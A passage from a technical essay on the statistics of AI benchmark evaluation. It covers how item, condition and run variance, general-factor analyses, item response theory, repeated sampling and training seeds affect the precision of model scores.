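| Item by condition | how much a condition helps or hurts a particular item, beyond its average effect | more items or more conditions |
| Run | the outcome of the same item under the same condition | more items, conditions or runs |

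Condition and item are main effects, and item by condition is an interaction. Messing's formula for prompts has the same form. The shared-rate model has only the condition and run terms, with J = 1, and the independent-rates model has only the item and run terms. Only σ²(condition)/J remains as the number of items grows without limit, whereas the first three terms remain as the number of runs does.

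For a numerical example, keep the mean at 70% and let the standard deviations be 2 points for conditions, 40 for items and 10 for item by condition. A single pass-or-fail outcome has a total variance of 0.21, which leaves about 20 points for runs. An evaluator who has run 500 items once can then spend 2,000 more attempts in three ways:

| Design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one condition, one run | 500 | 2.86 points |
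| 500 items, one condition, five runs | 2,500 | 2.75 points |
| 2,500 items, one condition, one run | 2,500 | 2.20 points |
| 500 items, five conditions, one run | 2,500 | 2.05 points |

The best choice depends on the size of the condition term. If conditions moved the average by only half a point, 2,500 items would give a standard error of 1.04 points and five conditions would give 1.86.

Splitting the original 500 items among five conditions, 100 to each, would give the overall mean a standard error of 2.23 points, but it would measure the condition term poorly. Each condition's score would have a standard error of 4.6 points from its own items and runs, which is too large to reveal a 2-point shift. When all 500 items run under every condition, differences in item difficulty cancel when the conditions are compared, and the noise in each score falls to 1 point.

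The design also determines which terms an evaluator can estimate separately:

| Design | What the data can separate |
|---|---|
| One condition, one run | none of the terms |
| One condition, several runs | run, from item and item by condition together |
| Several conditions, one run | condition and item, from item by condition and run together |
| Several conditions, several runs | all four |

*Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to altered versions of the same question, uses one run per item and alteration. According to its appendix, run-to-run variance can't be estimated separately and is part of the within-item component. Its analysis also treats the alterations as nested within items, meaning each item has its own set, so a shift common to all items is also counted in that component. A large within-item component could therefore come from shared shifts, from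 alterations that raise scores on some items and lower them on others, or from chance in the answers. Only shared shifts would create a floor as items are added.

The formula assumes that the deviations are independent, which matters most for the interaction term. If a prompt template helps with every geometry item, the deviations for those items are correlated, and the term shrinks with the number of topics rather than the number of items. Messing's model also requires all the prompt wordings to measure the same thing. A wording that changes the task adds variance unrelated to the reliability of the original evaluation.

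When more than one kind of condition varies, each kind has its own main effect and its own interaction with items, and the kinds can also interact with each other. For example, a judge may be unusually strict under only one prompt wording, which affects every item. Messing's formula therefore divides the prompt-by-judge term by the number of prompts and judges but not by the number of items, so this term is also part of the floor.

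## Does a common difficulty factor create a floor? Evidence from many models

A language model that solves one item in a suite tends to solve the others too. Across many models, the correlation between two items can be more than a hundred times the 0.0019 that capped the effective number at 525. This correlation comes from differences between models, which play no part in the score of one particular model. Using it in the shared-rate formula for that score would wrongly give a suite of thousands of items an effective number of only a handful.

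### How much of the variation one factor carries

Factor analysis takes a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and represents the correlations between tests by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. Principal component analysis is similar but also covers the variance specific to each test.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) credits Burnell and colleagues with the first factor analysis of language models, in 2023. Ilić and Gignac analyzed a much larger sample in 2024 and found a single general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used newer benchmarks. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration.

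| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of total variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |

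The share depends heavily on which tests and models go into the table. The 90% comes from five benchmarks that rank models in much the same way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also examined MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with the programming benchmark HumanEval. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set that included vision and computer-use tasks, and the largest component explained only about half the variance. A smaller component, of borderline significance, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest because they were strong at acting as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics.

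A wide range of models also raises the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, and the largest factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true drop could be zero.

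These figures describe whole benchmarks. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) analysed items within one suite in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They used 6,544 model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and university subjects. In six subjects they picked from the extremes, the first component explained between 21% (high school mathematics) and 64% (high school psychology) of the variance between items. The mathematics items were hard for most of these models and did not separate strong models from weak ones well.

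Nobody is sure why one dimension dominates. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that the training objective all language models share, predicting internet text, outweighs whatever developers do afterwards. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want all of them. Which explanation is right matters for predicting how a model will do on untested tasks, but it doesn't affect the variance of one model's score, since both are about why models differ from each other.

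### Ability, difficulty and local independence

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, makes this precise. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model one ability θ and each item one difficulty b on the same scale:

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model two units below passes 12% of the time. Common extensions let some items separate models more sharply than others, or give weak models a minimum success rate. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar approach for whole benchmarks, with a logistic curve for each benchmark that converts a single capability number into an expected score.

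The theory also assumes local independence, which means that outcomes are independent of one another once a model's ability and the items' difficulties are fixed. For example, a model with ability 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 with probability 73% and one of difficulty 2 with probability 27%, so it passes both with probability 20%, the product of the two. But if we pick a model without knowing its ability, a pass on the first item suggests that the model is able, which makes a pass on the second more likely. Outcomes on the two items are therefore correlated across models, even though they are uncorrelated for any one model.

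If local independence holds, the error in a model's estimated ability goes to zero as items are added. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built on this principle. Each item adds information about the model's ability, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. In the Rasch model, an item that the AI model passes with probability p adds p(1 − p), so items it passes about half the time add the most. By choosing informative items for each model, the test needed only 41 of the 5,600 items kept from the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag to get within 0.157 units, on average, of the ability estimated from all 5,600.

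Takayama and Shimizu likewise found, in simulations with 25 to 1,000 items, that the error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items. But they drew every response independently, so their result confirms the formula without showing that real test suites satisfy its independence assumption.

### Two groups of models

Suppose all items are equally hard, and half of all models pass each item with probability 0.3 and half with probability 0.7. The average success rate is 0.5 and its variance across models is 0.04, so the correlation between two items across models is

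ρ = 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.16

If we estimate the average score over all models from one model picked at random, its items are equivalent to at most 1/0.16 = 6.25 independent ones, however many it answers, and the standard error never falls below 20 points. This floor applies to claims about language models in general, and only testing more models lowers it. Those models also need to be reasonably independent, and fifty variants of the same open model would not meet that condition.

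For one named model, the success rate is fixed at either 0.3 or 0.7. At either rate, a single outcome has a variance of 0.21, so the variance of the mean score over N items is 0.21/N, which goes to zero as items are added.

The 20-point spread that creates the floor for the population average is exactly what an evaluator who compares models wants to measure. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between models:

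reliability = Nρ / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This is ρ multiplied by the effective number. As the effective number approaches its cap, reliability approaches 1.

| Items | Effective number, for the average over all models | Reliability of differences between models | Standard error for one named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 46 points |
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.66 | 14 points |
| 100 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 4.6 points |
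| 400 | 6.2 | 0.99 | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.5 points |

Using more than 100 items barely improves the estimate of the average over all models, but going from 100 to 10,000 items cuts the standard error for a single model tenfold.

The reliability is 0.99 partly because these models differ so much. If the two groups passed 45% and 55% of items instead, ρ would be 0.01 and 400 items would give a reliability of only 0.80. The standard error for a specific model would only rise from 2.3 to 2.5 points. So the correlation between items across models depends mostly on which other models are in the table, and a large first factor is no reason to widen the error bar on one model's score.

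### When the items share something else

This changes if the items also share an influence unrelated to the claimed capability. Suppose the answer format in the two-group example suits some models better than others. In each group, it raises the success rate of half the models by 5 points and lowers that of the other half by 5.

A model that would pass 70% of items in a neutral format now passes either 75% or 65%. With 10,000 items the standard error is under half a point, but the score is still 5 points from the 70% the evaluator wanted to measure. Two equally capable models can differ by 10 points, and adding items only makes that difference look more certain. With 400 items the reliability is 0.99, but only 93% of the variance in scores comes from capability, and adding items can't raise that share above 94%.

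For a specific model, this error is a bias, because new items in the same format would shift the score the same way. It becomes a variance floor if the evaluator could reasonably have chosen another format, as with prompt wording. Leaked test questions or one author's habits can have the same effect when they are present throughout the suite.

A strong first factor does not rule out other dimensions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that items can have a high average correlation and still measure several dimensions. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found several in HarmBench, a safety benchmark whose score people may read as a measure of how consistently models refuse harmful requests. They used the results of 81 models on 398 items: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests for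 copyrighted text.

To test whether one ability was enough to predict the results, the researchers hid a fifth of them and predicted those from the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to what happened. The best statistical model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322, while a model with a separate ability for each kind of item had 0.258. Ability on direct requests and ability on contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but their correlations with ability on the copyright items were only 0.45 and 0.60.

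Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. If so, about a quarter of the HarmBench score measures memorisation as well as refusal, and a version ten times as long with the same mix of items would have the same problem. Two abilities still predicted the remaining items slightly better than one after the copyright items were excluded, so copyright is only part of the explanation.

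Answer format had a large effect on which BIG-Bench Hard items some models got right. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from the benchmark. In one task, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The two models appear similar from their scores on the task, 49% and 51%, but if it had contained only the "Yes" items, BgGPT would have scored 100% and Hebrew-Gemma 0%.

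Such a tendency almost cancels in the mean when the answers are split nearly evenly, as the opposite effects on algebra and geometry did earlier, but other tendencies don't cancel. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from which answers happened to be correct, then ranked the models without that contribution. Of two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers, one fell from 396th to 814th and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

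The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better, and a second factor seems to be easier to find than to remove. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings from scoring answer labels such as "A" with rankings from scoring the full text of the options. Adjusting for the labels lowered the rank correlation between the two from 0.98 to 0.88.

### What tests of local independence can detect

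The usual test of local independence is Yen's Q3, the correlation across models between two items' residuals. A residual is the outcome minus the success rate that the fitted item-response model predicts. Li and colleagues computed Q3 for five benchmarks, with between 3,467 and 4,680 models each. Average Q3 ranged from 0.002 to 0.011 across the benchmarks, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20 on an adjusted version. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and suspect that the exceptions share a template or topic.

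That is good evidence against large clusters of dependent items, but weaker evidence against a small influence on all items. A floor depends on the average over all pairs, and even an average of 0.002 is about what capped the effective number at 525. These averages also can't be put directly into the formula, because the fitting procedure distorts them. It chooses each model's ability so that its predicted and observed results balance. In the version that Takayama and Shimizu use, the weighted differences between the two must add up to almost exactly zero for each model. Anything that raises a model's results on every item therefore raises its estimated ability and has little effect on Q3.

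The number of suspicious pairs also depends on how well the model fits. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) simulated student grades that depended on two abilities. Even with an item-response model that allowed for more than one ability, an average of 46 of 190 course pairs violated the Q3 criterion, possibly because the model's parameters were hard to estimate.

As a more demanding check, Luo and colleagues hid 57,400 responses at a time from a table of 100 models and predicted them. Their baseline already let each model's ability vary with the combination of task and correct answer. Letting particular models also do better on particular items lowered the log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332, and it helped in all ten trials. One ability per model and one difficulty per item are therefore not enough to describe BIG-Bench Hard, though deviations that raise a model's score on some items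 and lower it on others may still cancel in its mean score.

No test on such a table can detect a condition that has the same effect as a change in ability. If a prompt raises one model's θ − b by the same amount on every item, the results are identical to those of a slightly more able model under a neutral prompt. Local independence can therefore hold perfectly even when the choice of prompt shifts every model's score by several points.

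The same limit applies to the mixed models that Keller and colleagues fitted to results from 22 language models, though these did reveal useful facts about the benchmarks. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was particularly difficult for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to what the models found hard. However, the narrower intervals for generalized accuracy depend on the statistical model being "well specified", as NIST puts it, so they can't be evidence that it is. NIST says evaluators can check some of the assumptions, but neither the between-question nor the within-question variance measures how much a language model's average score would have changed under another prompt.

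## Experiments that repeat answers to the same items

With only one result per model and item, it is impossible to tell a hard item from an unlucky answer. Repeated runs make this possible and also show how much repetition reduces uncertainty. The variance of a mean score is (B + W/R)/N, where B is the variance between items, W is the run-to-run variance, R is the number of runs per item, and N is the number of items. More runs shrink only W/R, so they help more when W is large compared with B.

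### The most that extra runs can do

Dividing the variance with one run per item by the variance with unlimited runs gives

(B + W) / B = 1 + W/B

Zhou and colleagues call this factor the variance ceiling, because repetition can't reduce a score's variance by more. It equals 1/ρ, where ρ = B/(B + W) is the correlation between two runs of the same item. The width of an interval is proportional to the standard error, so unlimited runs shrink it to √ρ times its width with one run.

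The experiment measured the ceiling with 16 models and 99 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website whose own judge tested the programs. Each model answered every problem five times under each of two prompt templates, for 15,840 runs in all. The summary figures exclude two models that had inconsistent settings. For the other 14, under the more detailed prompt, the median ρ was 0.74 and the median ceiling was 1.34. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model, by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, the largest reduction, and by only 2% for Qwen-Turbo.

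The gains are small because repeated runs of a problem usually give the same result. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems.

GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its runs, shows how much the choice of interval matters:

| How the 95% interval treats the 495 runs | Width |
|---|---|
| As independent outcomes | 8.6 points |
| As five runs each of 99 problems, for a claim about new problems | 18.2 points |
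| As five runs each of 99 problems, for a claim about those 99 | 4.1 points |

Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling three of their models. The intervals that treated all runs as independent contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, instead of 95%.

Repeated runs can reduce uncertainty more on tasks where the model searches the web or uses tools. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The lowest correlation was for GPT-4o on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time. At that correlation, unlimited runs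 would make the interval around the mean score 45% narrower than one run per question would.

With 64 runs per question, treating runs as independent is a serious mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues give a standard error formula that makes this mistake, and for GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level it would give a margin of ±1.4 points. But they report a margin of ±8.7 points, which is about right for new questions.

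### When to buy a run and when to buy an item

If adding items takes no extra effort and the total number of runs is fixed, one run per item gives the lowest variance. The run-to-run part of the variance, W/(NR), depends only on the total number of runs, while the between-item part, B/N, falls with every new item. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, B is five times W and the total is 400 runs. Using 100 items with four runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 items with 40 runs each.

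But good items cost money, because somebody has to write them and check the answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore include both costs. If each item costs c_item and each run c_run, the whole evaluation costs N(c_item + R·c_run). For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(B + W/R) × (c_item + R·c_run) = B·c_item + W·c_run + R·B·c_run + W·c_item/R

Only the last two terms depend on R. One rises with R and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

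R* = √[(W/B) × (c_item/c_run)]

For the LeetCode problems, W/B is about 0.28. If a new problem costs $50 and a run costs 50 cents, the cost ratio is 100 and R* is about 5. Because runs come in whole numbers, running every problem twice is better than running each once only when R* exceeds √2, which requires a cost ratio above about 7. Zhou and colleagues say that repetition becomes worthwhile at a lower cost ratio, about 3.5, where R* passes 1.

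Choosing a slightly wrong number of runs, R, has little effect on the interval's width. Using five runs when 16 is best makes the interval 1.3% wider than necessary, and using five when 1.6 is best makes it 9% wider. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the better reason to repeat items is to be able to estimate B and W, for which two or three runs are enough.

The rule leaves out variance from conditions. Including it would not change R*, because it adds the same amount whatever N and R are. However, adding items or runs would reduce the total variance by a smaller proportion, since neither reduces the variance from conditions.

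### Ten thousand answers to each problem

Bay and Yearick reanalysed a much larger experiment. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had collected 10,000 answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to each of 128 from MATH, which has harder competition problems. Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation between answers to the same problem:

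| Suite | Model | Mean score | ρ | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama 3 70B | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 |

For predicting a model's score on new problems, 10,000 answers to one problem provide about as much information as two independent outcomes. The smaller model's 1.28 million answers on GSM8K give a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.7 points for a single answer to each problem. A single answer to each of 272 problems would have been just as precise.

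Bay and Yearick call 1/ρ the "correlation ceiling". The cap on the effective number in the shared-rate model has the same formula, but in that model the whole evaluation is one correlated group, so adding items doesn't raise the cap. Here the runs of each item form a separate group, so N items can be worth up to N/ρ independent outcomes. Ten times as many GSM8K problems would raise the limit from 272 to 2,720. Bay and Yearick therefore advise evaluators to add problems rather than samples.

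The ceiling also applies only to the precision of a mean score. If someone can check answers, extra attempts still help find a correct one. Within 10,000 attempts, both models solved at least 98% of the problems at least once.

The analysis assumes that a problem's success rate stays the same throughout. Bay and Yearick tested this with another set of logs, released by researchers at Hugging Face. In these logs, the small model Llama 3.2 1B answered 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If success rates drifted between sessions, a problem's session averages would differ by more than random variation in individual answers could explain. They did, by an amount corresponding to a correlation of 0.0007 between answers to the same problem in the same session (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). For a problem that the model solves half the time, this means the success rate varies between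 sessions with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points.

That is negligible next to the correlation of 0.40 from differences in difficulty, and Bay and Yearick describe it as near zero. Even so, a correlation of 0.0019 was enough to cap the effective number at 525 when every item shared it. Their figures imply that a typical problem's success rate varied between sessions with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The mean score's standard deviation would also be about 0.9 points if all 500 problems moved together, but only about 0.04 if they moved independently. The estimate treats each problem separately, so it can't distinguish these cases. The interval also doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having only five sessions, because it comes from resampling the 500 problems.

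### Why runs matter more in comparisons

Wang seems to contradict these findings. In paired comparisons across more than 100,000 pairs of models and many suites, run-to-run noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise, so averaging over runs helped a great deal. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs.

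The results agree once one writes out the variance of a difference. Suppose models 1 and 2 each attempt the same N items R times:

variance of the difference = [B₁ + B₂ − 2C + (W₁ + W₂)/R] / N

C is the covariance between the two models' success rates across items. It reduces only the item part, because luck in one model's answers has nothing to do with luck in the other's. If the models have the same B and W, and their success rates have a correlation of r, this becomes

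variance of the difference = [2B(1 − r) + 2W/R] / N

Take 500 items, two models that each pass about half of them, and a ρ of 0.75, close to the LeetCode median. Let r be 0.9, so that pairing removes nine tenths of the item variance:

| What the evaluator estimates | Standard error, one run | Standard error, unlimited runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 2.2 points | 1.9 points | 13% |
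| Difference between models, different items | 3.2 points | 2.7 points | 13% |
| Difference between models, same items | 1.8 points | 0.9 points | 52% |

With one run per item, run-to-run variance accounts for more than half of the variance of a paired difference whenever 1 − r is less than W/B. At a ρ of 0.75, r must be above two thirds. At a ρ of 0.5, W equals B, so any positive correlation between the models is enough. Wang's data suggest that 0.5 is fairly typical, because the items' success rates fitted a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's mean score, and such a distribution always has a ρ of 0.5.

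The LeetCode results show the same shift. Zhou and colleagues compared neighbouring models in their ranking on the same problems, and 12 of the 15 pairs were still unresolved at the 95% level, including every comparison within the top three. For the three resolved pairs, the gap in scores and the reported probability that one model is better allow a rough calculation of the variances, here in squared percentage points:

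| Models | Item variance without pairing | Item variance with pairing | Run-to-run variance, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and QwQ-Plus | 23 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Turbo | 44 | 9 | 4 |

Without pairing, the item variance is two to ten times the run-to-run variance. With pairing, the run-to-run variance is slightly larger than the item variance for two of the pairs, and unlimited runs would narrow their intervals by about a third.

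Even so, an item variance of 9 leaves a standard error of 3 points that more runs cannot remove, so a difference must be about 6 points to be significant. All 12 unresolved gaps are smaller than that. If those pairs have a similar item variance, Zhou and colleagues could not have separated them by running the same 99 problems more times and would have needed more problems.

Averaging helps most when the models being compared are closely related, because the same items are hard for both. Wang gives the example of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for models to fix. The standard error from items was about a sixth of the standard error from runs, so averaging 36 answers per issue would cut the total to about a quarter. In the actual comparison, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with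 pairing alone, and 3.5 with pairing and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same 500 issues ten times with each of several agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. These numbers match a standard calculation with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and no item variance, so they apply to a gain on those 500 issues. For new issues, item variance counts too. Even if the two agents were as closely related as Wang's checkpoints, detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 12 runs. A gain of 1 point would take well over a thousand, because item variance alone would account for nearly all the permitted error.

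Enough averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In Wang's example, one model answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another does so 61% of the time. Enough runs would establish that the second has higher average accuracy, but a majority vote over many answers to each question would bring both to 100%.

### Temperature moves variance from runs to items

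The split between B and W for a given suite can change with the sampling temperature. Miller applies the example of evenly spread success rates, where B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, to true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so each success rate becomes either 0 or 1. The variance with one run stays the same, but W falls to zero and B, the part that more runs can't reduce, triples to 1/4.

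Wang observed a similar exchange on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do. In paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was larger than item noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Temperature probably explains some of the difference in ρ between the studies of single models. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74 at temperature 0.3, and Brown and colleagues found values between 0.41 and 0.61 at temperature 0.6, though the two studies also used different models and problems.

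Agents' scores still vary substantially between runs at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points, no lower than at the usual settings. Tiny numerical differences changed a word early in an attempt, which led the agent to try a different solution. Lowering the temperature also changed what they were measuring, since one agent's mean score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

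ρ for newer models is also hard to predict from older ones. Wang found that the success rates of better models cluster more at 0 and 1, which would make repetition less useful as models improve. In the LeetCode data, however, some of the strongest models had the lowest correlations. GPT-5 had a higher ρ than GPT-4o on GAIA but a lower one on FRAMES. Evaluators therefore have to measure ρ for the model, suite and temperature they use.

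### Conditions that stayed the same

These repeated answers cannot reveal a shift common to all items, because every run used the same prompt, model and grader. Zhou and colleagues did use two prompts, but the templates differed only in how detailed the instructions were. With 99 problems, their comparison could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 5 points, so it could easily have missed a 2-point variation in the shared rate.

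Asking the same judge to rate an answer again has a similar limit, because a judge that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each answer ten times and reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between ratings of the same answer. It puts the value of those ten ratings at between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

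The choice of worked examples in a prompt can contribute to either part of the variance, as the 10,000-answer experiment shows. Each prompt contained five examples. For GSM8K, Brown and colleagues picked new examples at random for each problem, so any effect they have on the score is part of the differences between problems and averages out as problems are added. For MATH, they used the same five examples for all 128 problems. If another five would have raised or lowered the model's score throughout, that shift is in all 1.28 million answers and can't be detected from the logs.

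## Experiments that repeat the training or the whole evaluation

Repeating the whole evaluation, or retraining the model, gives a new value to every factor that isn't held fixed. If one of those factors affects all the items, their scores will tend to rise and fall together across repetitions. The mean score will then vary more than the individual item results would suggest, and evaluators can measure this extra variance.

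### The excess-variance test

Suppose an evaluator has item-by-item results from many repetitions on the same n items, and item i passes in a share pᵢ of them. If the items were independent, the variance of the mean score would be the sum of p(1 − p) over the items, divided by n². The actual variance also contains the covariances between items, so

observed variance − expected variance = [(n − 1)/n] × average covariance between two items

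Multiplying the excess by n/(n − 1) gives the average covariance, and the square root of that covariance is the floor in percentage points. Differences in item difficulty don't affect the result, because the expected variance uses each item's own pass rate.

For example, if 500 items with an average p(1 − p) of 0.1 were independent, the mean score would have a variance of 2.0 squared points, or a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the standard deviation across repetitions is actually 2.0 points, the variance is 4.0 squared points. The excess variance is then 2.0 squared points, so the floor is about 1.4 points.

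Jordan (2023) proved in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that this estimate of the floor's variance is unbiased when the items are a random sample from a population. The estimate requires item-level results. The binomial formula needs only the mean score, but in Jordan's main experiment it overstated the variance by a factor of about 2.5, so using it would have hidden any floor smaller than the ordinary scatter.

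With few repetitions, the evaluator also has to correct the item variances by dividing by the number of repetitions minus one. Without this correction, ten repetitions of the 500-item example would typically show a floor of 0.4 points even if none existed.

The test detects only influences that change between repetitions, so a prompt that stays the same adds nothing to the spread. The spread also excludes item-sampling variance, a point Wang makes about studies that vary only the training seed.

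### Sixty thousand trainings of an image classifier

A training seed is the number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Jordan trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with a test set of 10,000. Jordan ran 60,000 trainings at each of several lengths, measured in epochs (passes through the training data), and changed only the seed between runs of the same length.

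The paper applies the same test to 1,000 classifiers trained on the larger image collection ImageNet, and to two sizes of the language model BERT. Jordan fine-tuned each size 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and tested each fine-tuned model on 1,725 pairs. All figures in the table are in percentage points. For BERT and ImageNet, the expected values follow from the other two columns.

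| Training | Observed standard deviation | Expected if items were independent | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

Some of the CIFAR-10 networks were really better than others after 4 epochs of training, but after 64 epochs nearly all the variation in their scores came from which individual test images each network happened to get right. The best and worst scores among the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs still differed by 1.4 points, but those two networks would have been almost equally accurate on new images.

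Jordan checked this by splitting the test set in half. The quarter of the long training runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of photographs, only five had a rate of models getting both right that was more than 2 points away from what independence predicts.

A floor of 0.033 points hardly matters in practice. For a claim about new photographs, 10,000 items give a standard error of about 0.23 points, and the test set would need nearly half a million items before the floor added as much uncertainty as the choice of items. Jordan could measure such a small floor only because 60,000 repetitions estimate a standard deviation to within about 0.3%.

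Independent variation on individual items adds about 0.8 points of scatter for both BERT models, so almost all of the difference in their total scatter comes from variation shared across items. BERT-large is known for unstable fine-tuning, in which some runs fail badly, and its accuracy varied by more than 15 points between seeds. With unlimited test sentence pairs, the standard deviation between its trainings would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08 points.

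### Unfamiliar test items

The floor also depends on how much the test resembles the training data. Jordan gave the same 1,000 ImageNet classifiers four other sets of images:

| Test set | Estimated floor |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, built to resemble the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 |

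Jordan did not know why the shifted sets had larger floors. The paper discusses one possible explanation from a theoretical analysis by Cohen-Wang and colleagues: training data does little to constrain a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so that behaviour depends more on the network's initial weights.

A seed that did well on one shifted test set usually had no advantage on another. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, but even there the score on one set explained only 14% of the variance in the score on the other. For every other pair of test sets, one score explained less than 1% of the variance in the other. Each suite therefore has its own uncertainty floor, and an average over several dissimilar suites can vary less than the individual suite scores do.

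Fixing the seed makes a training run repeatable only if everything else is identical too. When Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of a long CIFAR-10 training run, the resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, close to the 5.19% disagreement between two networks with entirely different seeds. The shared condition is therefore the whole training run rather than the seed alone, and any small change to the run amounts to a new draw.

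### Training seeds in language models

Repeating the training of a large language model is expensive, and most published repeats give only mean scores from a handful of runs. The excess-variance test can't be run without item-level results. But a small spread between the mean scores still limits how large the floor can be, because the floor can only be part of that spread.

The spread seems to be small for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way in most runs, but some were outliers.

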